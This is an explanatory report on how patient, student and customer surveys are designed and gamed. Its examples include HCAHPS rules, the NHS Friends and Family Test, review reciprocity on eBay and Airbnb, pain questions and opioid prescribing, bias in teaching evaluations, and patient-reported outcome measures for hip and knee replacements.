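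CMS's auditors inspect the survey firms' offices, procedures and materials, and check each quarter's data for outliers, such as unusually high or low response rates. They can also ask for "seeded" mailings, which include an auditor's address among the patients' to check that letters go out as required. Since July 2026, firms that survey by web must send seeded emails to their own staff at least quarterly. A hospital that breaks the rules must correct the problem, and may have a warning footnote placed beside its published scores or lose part of its annual payment increase. These checks work well on the survey firms, but they don't include observing staff on the wards, so the ban on coaching depends largely on staff obeying it or somebody reporting them.

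It is hard to say how much gaming the rules prevent, because every participating hospital must follow them and there are no participating hospitals without them to compare. The closest comparison is a survey elsewhere that began with much looser rules.

### The Friends and Family Test

British Prime Minister David Cameron announced the Friends and Family Test in May 2012 as a way to improve care and identify England's best hospitals. It began in hospital wards and emergency departments in April 2013 and reached all NHS services by April 2015. Patients said how likely they were to recommend the service to friends and family, and the NHS at first turned the answers into a Net Promoter-style score.

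The NHS used the net score for about a year. In 2014 it switched to the percentage of patients who were "likely" or "extremely likely" to recommend the service, according to *Making the NHS Friends and Family Test 'fit for the future'* (Potter, King and Graham, 2025). This changed how the score was calculated, but each hospital was still in charge of collecting its own patients' answers.

A larger revision followed a review in 2018 and 2019 that consulted more than 1,300 people. Patients and staff had said the recommendation question could be clearer. *Announcement of forthcoming changes to the Friends and Family Test* (Churchill, 2019) gave the replacement as "Overall, how was your experience of our service?" The NHS had tested it on a wide range of people, including children as young as eight. The six possible answers range from "very good" to "very poor" and include "don't know".

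When the new question took effect in April 2020, the NHS also loosened the collection rules. Hospitals no longer had to ask for feedback at discharge or within 48 hours of it. According to NHS England's *Using the Friends and Family Test to improve patient experience*, each organisation may choose its own collection method, place the question anywhere in a longer questionnaire, and decide how actively to promote it. The NHS stopped publishing a response rate because patients may answer as often as they like, which makes the rate impossible to calculate.

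Ratings of most services are still often more than 90% positive, and Potter and colleagues found little variation between results. They also point out that because replies are anonymous, one person could submit an essentially unlimited number. If a ward collected 200 genuine replies, 180 of them positive, 50 fake positive replies would raise its score from 90% to 92%. When most wards score above 90%, that small rise could move a ward a long way up a ranking.

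Differences in method can also make scores hard to compare, even when no one is manipulating them. If one hospital hands out cards while nurses are standing nearby and another sends a text message a week later, a gap between their scores may reflect how patients were asked, when they were asked or the care itself. *A Systematic Review of the Literature on the Validity, Reliability, and Utility* (King, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found 15 relevant studies of the test. Twelve examined its validity and mainly found limited associations between its scores and other indicators of quality. Only two examined its reliability. The review and the report share authors at Picker, a charity that runs patient surveys, including this test for some hospitals, so their findings are not independent.

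The new question was not enough to produce comparable scores when collection was uncontrolled. The results can't show how much it would have achieved under strict rules, because the wording and the rules changed together. The wording may also still be part of the problem. The test still asks for a global rating and still offers "good" as an answer, and Burt and colleagues found that patients who tick "good" often have complaints.

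The best evidence that collection methods matter comes from within the NHS. Besides the Friends and Family Test, the NHS runs national patient surveys, usually with representative samples and strictly controlled methods. NHS England's guidance says that hospitals can use those surveys, but not the Friends and Family Test, to compare themselves with others. Both programmes serve the same health system, so cultural differences between American and English patients can't explain the contrast.

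By then NHS England had changed the test's purpose. It now regards patients' written comments as the most important part, and recommends using the numbers only to follow one service over time. Differences in method between services matter less for that purpose, as long as each service keeps its own method constant. Loosely controlled collection can therefore be reasonable when nobody will use the results to rank or reward people. The test is still expensive, however. Potter and colleagues estimate that it costs England's 205 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, £10 million to £16 million a year, excluding staff time. They recommend keeping the test but making its results more comparable, possibly by sending the question to patients through the NHS App.

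### Reviews that can be answered back

Companies that survey their own customers have the same problem as hospitals. A car maker may want honest ratings of its dealers, but the dealer meets the customer first and can ask for a 10. The maker could copy the HCAHPS rules by using its own customer list, hiring an outside survey firm and penalising dealers who plead for high scores. There is little published evidence on whether car makers or call centres have done this successfully. Online markets offer better evidence because the company running the market controls the rating system and can change it for everyone or for a random share of users.

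In eBay's original system, buyers and sellers rated each other publicly. Sellers could wait for the buyer's rating and answer a complaint with one of their own, which gave unhappy buyers a reason to stay silent. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, documented this tit-for-tat in data from eBay and other sites, then tested remedies in laboratory markets. One remedy hid each side's rating until both had submitted theirs, and another added a rating that only buyers could give. In the laboratory, both made sellers' reputations more accurate and trade more efficient.

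eBay adopted a version of the buyers-only rating in 2007. Buyers could give a seller one to five stars on matters such as delivery time, and eBay published only averages, so the seller couldn't tell who had given what. In May 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers at all.

In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2016), Klein, Lambertz and Stahl studied the 2008 change using eBay's star ratings. These were anonymous both before and after the change, so a rise was unlikely to come from buyers feeling freer to speak. The ratings did rise significantly, while sellers left the market no faster than before. They concluded that existing sellers had started treating buyers better because honest public ratings now hurt sellers who gave bad service. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at eBay could account for part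 of the gain. Even so, it is one of the few cases in which repairing a score appears to have improved the service as well.

Airbnb tested the other remedy in a randomized experiment, which Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) describe in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*. For some users, Airbnb published each review as soon as a guest or host submitted it. For others, it kept reviews hidden until both had written one or the review period ended. Hiding reviews led people to write more of them, partly because they wanted to see what the other side had written. It also reduced retaliation and the trading of compliments, and ratings fell as a result. But Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that the more candid reviews were better at steering guests away from bad listings.

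Both remedies remove the respondent's fear of retaliation, which HCAHPS is meant to do by keeping patients' names from the staff who treated them. Neither remedy would stop a host from asking for five stars in person.

### The people who don't reply

Airbnb's change brought in more reviews, whereas many of the HCAHPS controls tend to reduce replies by ruling out some obvious ways of getting them. Hospitals can't pay patients to answer, send a letter announcing the survey, or go through the questionnaire with them before they leave.

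A low response rate makes surveys more expensive. In the sample-size example above, 26% of eligible patients replied. At 23%, the latest national figure, the same hospital would have to sample about 1,755 discharges a year instead of 1,551. A small hospital with fewer discharges than that must survey every eligible patient and accept a less precise score.

Sending more letters restores precision, but it doesn't capture the views of people who never reply. In the average hospital, 23% of surveyed patients reply and 72% of those give a 9 or 10, so satisfied repliers make up only about 17% of the patients surveyed. The true figure would be 17% if no non-repliers would have given a 9 or 10 and 94% if all of them would have, though neither extreme is plausible. CMS's 2006 trial found no need for a separate non-response correction, but about 30% of patients replied then.

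CMS has relaxed some controls to hear from more people. In 2009 it did not let anyone else answer for a patient, because it wanted only the patient's own experience. Since January 2025 a relative or other helper may answer with the patient's permission, which should bring in some people who are too ill to fill in a form. A helper's answers may differ from what the patient would have said, and a survey firm can't always tell who answered.

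## Changing the questions: reports of experience, new scales and dropped items

Even when a survey reaches the right people at the right time, they may not be able to answer its questions well. Hospitals and universities have therefore rewritten questions, changed answer scales, and sometimes deleted questions that seemed to do harm.

### Why ask what happened

To answer "How satisfied were you?", a patient has to recall the stay, decide which parts of it matter, weigh a kind nurse against a cold dinner, compare the result with what she expected, and turn all of that into a number. Two patients who received identical care can differ at any of these steps. To answer "How often did nurses listen carefully to you?", she mainly has to remember what happened and choose among "never", "sometimes", "usually" and "always". The survey's writer has already decided that listening matters. Her expectations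 and gratitude affect the answer less, although "carefully" is still a matter of opinion.

The CAHPS surveys rely heavily on questions of this second kind. CMS and the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality began developing them in 1995 because Americans had little information about other people's experiences of care, according to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*. They wanted standard surveys with comparable results. The version for doctors' offices has 31 questions, including twelve reports about care and only one global rating of the doctor or other provider, according to *Does an “EZ” Survey Improve the Data Quality of the Consumer Assessment*.

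Specific answers also help a hospital find problems. CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019) gives national figures for 2017, when 79% of patients said staff always explained what a new medicine was for, but only 53% said staff always described its side effects. A hospital can act on that gap, but it can't tell from a rating of 7 out of 10 what went wrong.

CMS's corrections for patient mix suggest that reports of experience also depend less on who is answering than ratings do, at least for some groups. For example, speaking Spanish at home shifts the overall rating far more than it shifts reports about nurses. A plausible reason is that people use a 0 to 10 scale differently but understand "always" in much the same way.

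Patients' health also affects global ratings. In a survey of rheumatology patients, *The influence of collecting patient-reported outcome measures on visit satisfaction* found that those who described their health as good, fair or poor had about half the odds of rating their provider highly, recommending the provider or being satisfied overall, compared with those in better health. Health affects reports of experience too, so CMS has to adjust them for it.

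Reports of experience are also subject to mode effects, because patients are more likely to answer "always" by telephone than by mail. Institutions that replace a global rating with such reports therefore still need to control how they run the survey.

A patient's reports of care and overall rating can also disagree without either being wrong. A patient whose nurses always listened may still give the hospital a 5 out of 10 because nobody told his family when the operation was over. A survey made up only of reports will miss whatever its designers left out. In *Stakeholder input on the CAHPS ambulatory surveys*, 72% of a panel of people who use the surveys chose the 0 to 10 rating of all health care as essential. Three of those who would leave out global ratings said the ratings were hard to act on.

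People still want a single number after a survey drops its global rating, so someone has to calculate one from the specific answers. *Overall scores as an alternative to global ratings in patient experience surveys* compares four methods of producing an overall score. With any such method, the analyst has to decide how much each topic counts, which patients do privately when they give a global rating.

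Asking patients to report specific behaviour creates another problem when staff are under pressure to improve their scores, because staff then know exactly which behaviour to increase. This does little harm if the behaviour is listening, since a nurse who listens more to score better is still listening more. But if more of the behaviour is not always better for the patient, a precise question could do more damage than a vague one. Critics said this had happened with questions about pain.

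### The HCAHPS pain questions

HCAHPS originally asked patients whether they had needed medicine for pain, how often their pain was "well controlled", and how often staff did "everything they could" to help with it. Staff only partly determine how well pain is controlled, and giving a stronger drug may be the quickest way to get a better answer to that question.

By 2016 many doctors said the pain questions encouraged them to prescribe opioids. One who had campaigned on the subject for four years, writing on the medical blog KevinMD (2016), called satisfaction scores a barrier to safe prescribing and asked how a doctor judged by them could refuse a patient more pain medication. Members of Congress and the American College of Emergency Physicians also wanted the questions removed, according to the U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' group. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2016) instead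 urged CMS to keep asking about pain and publishing the scores, but to leave them out of the payment formula until it had better questions.

In November 2016, CMS removed pain scores from its hospital payment formula, although it said there was "no empirical evidence" that the pain questions influenced prescribing. CMS (2016) said it wanted to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians might feel, and that controlling pain remained a proper part of hospital care. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges, the change took effect in fiscal year 2018 and hospitals' pain scores stayed public.

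The federal money at stake was small. HCAHPS scores determine roughly half a percent of a hospital's base Medicare payments, and pain was one of nine topics on the survey. If the topics counted equally, the pain score determined about 0.06% of those payments, or around $56,000 for a hospital that receives $100 million. A doctor whose own bonus or performance review depended on satisfaction scores could have felt much more pressure, and the federal change did not address hospitals' private bonus schemes.

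Two studies compared prescribing with pain scores, and they disagree. Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) examined 623,957 hospital stays by Medicare patients at 2,512 hospitals. On average, patients began filling opioid prescriptions within a week after 15.1% of stays. The rate was 0.89 percentage points higher at hospitals at the 75th percentile for well-managed pain than at hospitals at the 25th, a relative increase of 6%. This difference is modest, about a sixth of the spread across the middle half of hospitals, whose rates ranged from 12.3% to 17.4%. Opioids could raise scores, or hospitals that take pain seriously could both prescribe more and please more patients.

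Lee, Hu and Brummett (2017), in *Postoperative opioid prescribing and the pain scores on Hospital Consumer Assessment*, found no relationship between the two. They used insurance claims for 31,481 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals to measure the opioids patients obtained in the 30 days after discharge, and divided the hospitals into five groups by how much they prescribed. According to an account in the journal AJMC, 69.5% of patients in the lowest-prescribing group said their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the highest. Adjusting for patients' other illnesses and earlier opioid use did not change the result.

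Lee and colleagues concluded that Michigan hospitals could probably prescribe fewer opioids without losing points, but this doesn't settle whether the survey had encouraged prescribing. The study used claims from one insurer, while the scores covered patients of every insurer. It also counted prescriptions filled after the stay, while the survey asked about pain during it. Comparing hospitals can't detect a pressure that raised prescribing in all of them. Doctors could also have prescribed more because they believed it would help their scores, even if it didn't.

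Comparing prescribing before and after 2016 would test the accusation more directly. But a drop would be hard to interpret, because American opioid prescribing had been declining since 2012 and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued stricter guidance in 2016.

Meanwhile CMS replaced the three questions. The new ones asked whether patients had any pain, how often staff talked with them about how much pain they had, and how often staff talked with them about how to treat it. This answered the main criticism quite well, because staff control how often they have these conversations, and having more of them would rarely hurt a patient. A doctor who explains why an opioid is a bad idea, and what to take instead, has talked about how to treat the pain and deserves an "always".

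The new questions were dropped before anyone could learn much from them. CMS says that the SUPPORT Act, a 2018 law on opioid addiction, required it to remove them. Hospitals stopped asking them of patients discharged from October 2019, which cut the survey from 32 questions to 29 and saved each respondent about a minute. In its paperwork for the change, CMS also mentioned avoiding "any potential unintended consequences". By then pain scores no longer affected federal payment, so removing the questions could relieve only whatever pressure came from publicity and from hospitals' own use of the scores.

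HCAHPS lost its only questions about pain. A hospital that leaves patients in pain may still get a lower overall rating, but its scores no longer show that pain is the reason. CMS also strongly recommended that hospitals not add their own pain questions at the end of the survey, which would have been the easiest substitute. The questions were also dropped from a separate reporting programme for cancer hospitals (Quality Reporting Center, 2019), although managing pain is central to many cancer patients' care.

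Taking the questions out of the payment formula did little harm, because hospitals still asked them and the public could still see the results. Deleting them gave up that information for an unknown reduction in prescribing. Someone facing a similar accusation against a survey question would do better to remove it from the payment formula, reword it, and measure what happens before deleting it.

### The National Student Survey without its satisfaction question

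Britain's National Student Survey asks final-year undergraduates about their courses. Universities watch it closely because prospective students see the results and, in England, they count towards official teaching ratings. Until 2022, students answered most questions by rating statements such as "Staff are good at explaining things" on a five-point scale from "definitely agree" to "definitely disagree". The last question, number 27, asked about satisfaction with the course overall.

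The 2023 version changed the format and, in England, the last question. One question is "How good are teaching staff at explaining things?", with four answers from "very good" to "not at all good". Survey designers call this an item-specific scale, because the answers fit the question instead of measuring agreement. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and a direct question doesn't contain a statement to agree with. The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England and manages the survey, wanted students to understand the questions and interpret them consistently, according to Advance HE, a British higher education charity.

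The regulator removed question 27 in England to focus attention on particular aspects of quality. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept it because their regulators use it. Most people who answered the consultation objected. The Quality Assurance Agency, which reviews standards in British universities, said that only about a tenth of respondents supported the removal and argued that prospective students would be worse off without the answer (QAA, 2022). The regulator received 250 responses and went ahead with all seven of its proposals, which Wonkhe criticised in *I’m old enough to remember when consultations meant policy was up for*.

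More than 339,000 students answered the 2023 survey. According to Newswav (2023), 80% of respondents in Northern Ireland were satisfied with their course, compared with 77% in Scotland and 75% in Wales. There is no equivalent figure for England. The regulator grouped related questions into "theme measures", which it labelled experimental statistics. In a notice titled *All change for National Student Survey results* (2023), one university warned staff of considerable differences in the data and urged care in using them.

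The warning was sensible, because removing the neutral answer can raise a score by itself. Suppose 70 of 100 students agree that their teachers explain things well, 15 choose "neither agree nor disagree" and 15 disagree. The course scores 70% on the old scale. If the neutral students now have to choose and split evenly, it scores 77.5%, although nobody's opinion has changed. The increase depends on how many students used to be neutral, so some courses gain more than others. The survey changed its wording, answer labels and number of options in the same year, so comparing 2022 with 2023 can't separate the effects of these changes from those of a change in teaching.

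The regulator moved England away from a global rating by removing question 27, but students still have to make a judgement to answer "How good are teaching staff at explaining things?", as patients do with the NHS's reworded Friends and Family Test. A question about experience would ask how often a student left a lecture unable to follow it. Answer options that match the question better can reduce confusion, but they don't change what students are able to judge.

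The regulator plans to review the survey about every four years, according to FE News' *Students to be asked about mental wellbeing services and free speech*. If it tested new wording on randomly chosen students while the rest answered the old version, it could measure how much of any jump in scores comes from the format, much as CMS's trials did for survey mode.

### Fewer points on the scale

The number of points on a rating scale can affect how much prejudice influences the ratings. In *Scaling Down Inequality*, Rivera and Tilcsik (2019) studied a North American university that changed its student ratings of instructors from a 10-point scale to a 6-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, men had received higher ratings than women on the 10-point scale, and the gap disappeared on the 6-point scale.

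Rivera and Tilcsik also ran an experiment, because a change at one university could have other causes. Every participant read the same lecture transcript, but they randomly varied whether the lecturer had a man's or a woman's name and whether the rating scale had 10 points or 6. The gap again appeared only on the 10-point scale, and it could not reflect better teaching by men because the lecture was identical. They argue that people associate a perfect 10 with brilliance, and brilliance with men, but don't associate a 6 out of 6 with brilliance in the same way.

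Similarly, the racial gap in ratings disappeared on an online platform for home services when it replaced five stars with thumbs up or down. Before the change, workers from racial minorities averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, a research centre in Toronto. If every rating was a 4 or a 5, minority workers got about seven more 4s in every 100 jobs. A customer can give a 4 and still feel that it was a good rating, but with thumbs the same customer has to call good work bad or give it full marks.

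A short scale records less information. If nearly everyone gets a thumbs up, the score identifies only the worst performers and can't separate an adequate worker from an excellent one. This matters less to a platform that wants to drop bad workers than to a university that wants to choose whom to promote. The university's 6-point scale keeps more detail, but the evidence for it comes from only one university and one experiment, and the effect was concentrated in male-dominated fields. A department that adopts the scale should check whether its own gap shrinks.

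### Warning students about bias

Adding a paragraph about prejudice to the start of a questionnaire costs almost nothing. *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (Peterson, Biederman and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this in four large introductory courses at Iowa State University, two in biology and two in politics. In each subject, a woman taught one course and a man taught the other. Half the students in each course, chosen at random, received the usual online form. The other half first read that ratings affect instructors' careers, that unconscious bias leads students to rate women and instructors of colour lower than white men for the same teaching, and that they should try to resist stereotypes and concentrate on the course.

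On a five-point scale, students who had read the warning rated the two women 0.41 points higher overall and their courses 0.51 points higher. They also rated the women's effectiveness 0.30 points higher, but that difference was not statistically significant under the method better suited to a five-point scale. The men's ratings barely changed. Half a point is about as large as the bias found in earlier experiments, which would mean the warning removed nearly all of it.

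The evidence was limited, with only two women rated by a total of 159 students. Peterson and colleagues thought that some students might have overcompensated, and that the effect could fade once every questionnaire carried the warning. They still recommended that universities adopt some form of it.

Later trials gave inconsistent results. *Replication of an Intervention to Mitigate Gender Bias in Student Evaluations* (Mitchem, Rupnow and Jaeger, 2025) describes a trial of a similar warning across a biology department. *Bias intervention messaging in student evaluations of teaching* (Kim, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Australia and reviews earlier ones in France and Ohio. *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching* (Ayllón and Zamora, 2025) reports the largest trial, at the University of Girona in Spain, which randomly divided all 14,164 students eligible to rate their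 teachers into three groups. Two groups each received a different one-minute video by email, and the third received nothing.

| Trial | Message | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, four courses | Warning about unconscious bias | Women's rose; men's unchanged |
| France, 155 instructors | General appeal not to discriminate | No reduction in bias |
| France, same trial | Appeal plus evidence of past bias at that university | Women's rose, because of male students |
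| Ohio, about 400 instructors | Warning about unconscious bias | No significant effect |
| Ohio, same trial | Reminder that ratings affect careers | Only minority women's rose |
| One biology department, three semesters | Warning similar to Iowa's | Women's sometimes rose, often unchanged |
| Australia, 185 students | Warning about gender and language background | Fell overall, with female students marking down men from English-speaking backgrounds |
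| Girona | Video about unconscious bias | Men's fell; women's unchanged |
| Girona | Video saying that women get lower ratings, often from male students | Male students rated women lower still |

The French and Spanish results are almost opposites. In France, telling students plainly that male students had discriminated worked, and a general appeal did not. In Girona, the general video narrowed the gap, while the plainer one provoked the male students it accused, mainly the minority of men on courses such as nursing and education. The settings may explain some of the difference, since the French message cited evidence from the students' own university and the Girona video cited research in general.

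A warning that works may still correct by the wrong amount. At Girona, men's ratings fell by 0.069 points among students who had received the general video, but earlier research had put the typical gap in men's favor there at 0.046. Sending the video to a third of students would lower men's average by about 0.023, half the gap, while sending it to everyone would lower it by 0.069 and leave women ahead. The overshoot might be larger, because YouTube recorded only 1,238 viewings for the 9,433 students who received a link, and the estimate includes students who never watched. It might also be smaller, since the gap varies a lot between departments.

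None of these trials measured how much students learned, so a narrower gap doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate. A promotion committee shouldn't treat scores as fair just because students saw a warning first. A university that wants to use a warning can randomly give it to half the students in each class, as Iowa State did, and compare the two halves' ratings before deciding whether to keep it.

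## Asking patients about their health before and after treatment

Rewording a survey can't help a patient judge something she doesn't yet know, such as whether her new hip will let her climb stairs next year, but a hospital can wait and ask her then. A patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) is a questionnaire in which patients describe their pain, function or health, usually before and after treatment. Under the standard definition, which *Time is now to consider how we evaluate person-centred care* quotes, the report must come directly from the patient, and no doctor may amend or interpret it.

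Patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs) are questionnaires about patients' physical health and daily life, not their opinion of the service. Patients complete one before treatment and one after, and the hospital's score is the change between the two. A patient who disliked the nurses can therefore raise the score if her health improves, and a grateful patient can lower it if she still can't sleep for pain.

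### Scoring a hip replacement

For hip replacements, the English NHS uses the Oxford Hip Score. Patients answer twelve questions about the previous four weeks. Each answer earns between 0 points (worst) and 4 points (best), so the total runs from 0 to 48. Suppose a retired teacher fills in the questionnaire shortly before her operation and again six months after it:

| Questions | Before | After | Maximum |
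|---|---|---|---|
| Pain: usual, sudden, at night, when standing up, when working (5) | 4 | 17 | 20 |
| Moving: walking distance, limping, stairs (3) | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Daily life: washing, socks, travel, shopping (4) | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 15 | 40 | 48 |

Her gain is 25 points. Before comparing hospitals, the NHS adjusts for case mix, as CMS does for satisfaction scores. A statistical model predicts each patient's later score from their starting score and characteristics such as age, other illnesses and neighbourhood poverty. If the model predicts 38 for the teacher, she did 2 points better than expected. A hospital's adjusted gain is the national average gain plus the average difference between its patients' actual and predicted scores. If the national gain is 22 points and the hospital's patients finish 1.5 points below their predictions on average, its adjusted gain is 20.5 points.

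Patients also answer two general questionnaires, according to NHS England's *Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) in England, Final 2024/25 data*. One, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. On the other, they rate their overall health from 0 to 100. General measures make it possible to compare treatments, but a bad back or sore foot can hide the benefit of a new hip.

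### What England gained from measuring

In April 2009, the Department of Health began requiring hospitals to collect patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs) from NHS patients having hip replacements, knee replacements, varicose vein surgery or groin hernia repairs, though patients could decline. The department expected the results to help patients choose a hospital, show surgeons where to improve, and perhaps influence what hospitals were paid, according to NHS England's *National Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) Programme Consultation Report* (2017).

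Varagunam, Hutchings and colleagues examined the first three years in *Impact on hospital performance of introducing routine patient reported outcome measures* (2014) and found little apparent effect on providers. Results after hip and knee replacement improved by only about 0.03 standard deviations. Hernia results did not improve, varicose vein results got slightly worse, and the differences between providers did not shrink.

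The programme also struggled to identify unusually good or bad hospitals. Among hip replacement providers, 35% were outliers in at least one year, but only 6% were consistently outliers. Regression to the mean may partly explain this, since extreme results are usually due in part to luck, which seldom repeats.

Luck probably doesn't explain all the outliers. If outliers occurred only by chance, about 13% of providers would have to be outliers each year for 35% to be outliers at least once in three years. Only about one provider in 400 would then be an outlier all three times, far fewer than the 6% that were. A few hospitals probably get better or worse results than the rest, but a single year's figures are a poor guide to which ones.

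Hospitals received the results too late to use them easily. According to NHS England, up to 28 months could pass between a patient's first questionnaire and final publication, so surgeons could argue that the figures described a service that had since changed. Many respondents to a 2016 consultation did not use the data at all. But collection cost only about £825,000 a year, less than a tenth of what Potter and colleagues estimate for the Friends and Family Test.

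In 2017, NHS England dropped its questionnaires for varicose vein and hernia surgery. Surgeons were treating far fewer varicose veins by then, and the condition seldom disables anyone. Surgeons repair hernias mainly to prevent an emergency later, often in patients with few symptoms, so a questionnaire about symptoms misses most of the benefit. There was also no questionnaire specific to hernias. Patient-reported outcome measures suit treatments meant mainly to relieve something the patient can feel.

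### Fewer patients reply

The hip and knee programme continued, but fewer patients completed it. These are the figures for hips from NHS England's *Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) in England, Final 2023/24 data* and its 2024/25 release:

| Year | Operations | Replies before surgery | Replies after surgery | Later replies per 100 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 78,000 | 67,000 | 51,000 | 65 |
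| 2023/24 | 78,000 | 55,000 | 21,000 | 27 |
| 2024/25 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 33 |

Knee operations followed the same pattern, falling from 71 later replies per 100 operations in 2014/15 to 26 in 2023/24. NHS England suggests that the pandemic and cuts to its own resources may have contributed. Some replies may also have been collected but left out of the published totals. The 2024/25 figures include hospitals using a data supplier whose questionnaires may have been missing from recent reports, so part of that year's recovery may come from a change in counting.

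In January 2026, NHS England proposed not to publish the next release as an official statistic because of low response rates and problems with its old data systems. It then published the 2024/25 figures as "management information" and advised caution in using them. NHS England's *Data Quality Statement* says that the case-mix method was last updated in 2013. It also contains what looks like a leftover editor's note, which suggests telling readers that "we can provide no assurance about the correctness of the data".

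A hospital gets no result when too few of its patients complete both questionnaires. Only 60 of the 129 independent hospitals that reported PROMs for NHS patients had enough data to calculate an adjusted gain, according to *Quality and safety in the independent healthcare sector 2025* (2025), published by their trade association, IHPN.

### Much better, but not excellent

The later English questionnaire also asks patients how their problems compare with before the operation, and how they would describe its results. NHS England labels the first question "success" and the second "satisfaction". In 2023/24, 84.8% of hip patients said they were "much better", but only 46.1% described the results as "excellent", the top answer. For knee patients, the figures were 73.5% and 29.8%.

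"Excellent" is a harder standard than "much better", and hip patients who chose "very good" were presumably satisfied too. But the gap can't be put down to the rest of the hospital stay, because both questions concern the same operation and the satisfaction question doesn't mention nurses or food. Patients judge the result against what they hoped for, but to judge the change they only need to remember how bad the hip was. A patient who can walk to the shops again may still have hoped to play tennis. Hospitals should give more weight to the change when judging whether their surgery works, but the gap can help show whether they prepared patients for a realistic recovery.

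### The American measure

The United States has made a similar measure compulsory for planned inpatient hip and knee replacements in patients aged 65 or over whose care Medicare pays for directly. Hospitals must collect the data for operations from July 2024 onwards. Patients fill in a short questionnaire about the joint before surgery and again 300 to 425 days afterwards, according to CMS's *July 2025 Public Reporting HSRs* (2025). The questionnaires, the HOOS, JR for hips and the KOOS, JR for knees, give a score from 0 to 100.

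CMS doesn't average the gains. It counts the patients who improved by at least 22 points for a hip or 20 for a knee, which it calls a "substantial clinical benefit". It then adjusts for risk factors such as back pain and health literacy, and gives extra weight to the kinds of patients who seldom reply. The last step is a ratio:

hospital's score = (predicted share improving ÷ expected share improving) × national share

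The predicted share reflects the hospital's own results, and the expected share is what an average hospital would achieve with the same patients. If the predicted share is 60%, the expected share is 65%, and 69% of patients improve nationally, the hospital scores 60 ÷ 65 × 69%, or 63.7%.

Even this measure depends partly on satisfaction. To set the thresholds, researchers asked patients whether they were satisfied with their improvement and looked for the gain that went with satisfaction, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3639*, which covers a version of the measure for individual clinicians. The patients' hopes therefore helped determine how much improvement counts.

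Hospitals must submit complete data from before and after surgery for at least half of their eligible patients. CMS gives the example of a hospital with six eligible patients. Four completed the questionnaire before surgery and four completed the one after, which is 67% each time, but only three completed both. The hospital's response rate is therefore 50%, which just meets the requirement.

A hospital that submits too few questionnaires loses a quarter of its annual payment increase. The increase is usually 2% to 4% and applies to all its Medicare inpatient claims, according to *IQR Resources* from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The penalty would therefore be about 0.5% to 1% of those payments, at least as much as depends on HCAHPS scores. A hospital that submits enough questionnaires avoids the penalty even if its patients improve very little.

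Many hospitals may struggle to meet the 50% rule. CMS held a voluntary round for operations in the first half of 2023, and only 42 hospitals produced even one complete pair of questionnaires. Among those with enough data for a score, response rates ranged from 5% to 100%, and just over half reached 50%. Scores averaged 69% and ranged from 47% to 82%. These hospitals had volunteered, so they were probably better prepared than most.

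Results from ordinary practice are worse. Hodson, McKegg and colleagues found complete pairs of before-and-after surveys for fewer than 33% of patients at four surgical sites in 2021 and 2022 (*Challenges in Meeting Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, 2025). One-year response rates are 20% to 40% at many centres (Shapiro and Rivera, *AAOS resources support PROM adoption amid new CMS reporting requirements*, 2026). Those figures mostly predate the penalty, which may make hospitals try harder to collect responses.

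CMS plans to publish the first compulsory results in summer 2027. It had meant to update the public response rates in summer 2026 but withheld them until a later release, according to its *July 2026 Hospital Quality Public Reporting Data Refresh* (2026), which gave no reason. From January 2028, a compulsory payment scheme for joint replacements will use the measure as one of five in a combined quality score, according to *CJR-X* (2026) by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars.

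### Is a patient's own report harder to game?

Patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs) are less vulnerable to the most common trick, which is pleading for a high score. A nurse can ask a departing patient for a 10, but it would be odd to ask her to report, six months later, that she can put on her socks. Patients also have less reason to be polite once they have left the ward. But the gain is the difference between scores before and after treatment, so a hospital can inflate it by lowering the score from before treatment.

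Staff hand out the first questionnaire, and about a fifth of English hip and knee patients had help filling it in during the programme's first year. A patient who fears losing her place on the waiting list may also exaggerate her symptoms without prompting. The English adjustment removes much of the benefit of understating the starting score, because a lower starting score also lowers the predicted later score. If each point of starting score adds 0.3 points to the prediction, understating the start by 5 points raises the raw gain by 5 points but the adjusted gain by only 1.5.

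With a fixed threshold, a small distortion in one score can change whether a patient passes. A knee patient who goes from 50 to 68 has gained 18 points and misses the American threshold. If her starting score is recorded as 47, her gain becomes 21 points and she meets it.

Surgeons could also improve their results by choosing which patients to treat. The American Association of Hip and Knee Surgeons warned in its *Health Policy Fellow Update* (2024) that surgeons may hesitate to operate on people unlikely to reach the threshold, which could reduce access to care. Some respondents to the English consultation feared the same if managers used PROMs to penalise individual surgeons. Surgeons may soon be able to predict quite well which patients will fall short. *Preoperatively predicting failure to achieve the minimum clinically important difference* reports that machine-learning models could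 reliably identify patients at high risk of this before knee surgery.

Some of these refusals would be good medicine. A patient with mild symptoms has little to gain, so advising them to wait may be right. Such a patient may also start too high on the scale to show the required improvement. *Defining Clinically Meaningful Thresholds for 12-Month Patient-Reported Outcomes in Total Hip Arthroplasty* found that about one hip patient in ten started above 34 on the Oxford score and so could not gain the 14.5 points that a single threshold required.

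Refusing a diabetic patient in severe pain who would gain 15 points would deny her an operation that would help her a lot but still count as a failure. Hodson and colleagues found that patients with diabetes or earlier opioid use were less likely to reach the American thresholds, as were non-white patients having knee replacements. Risk adjustment should protect a surgeon who treats such patients, but only if the model includes the factors that make them less likely to improve and the surgeon trusts it.

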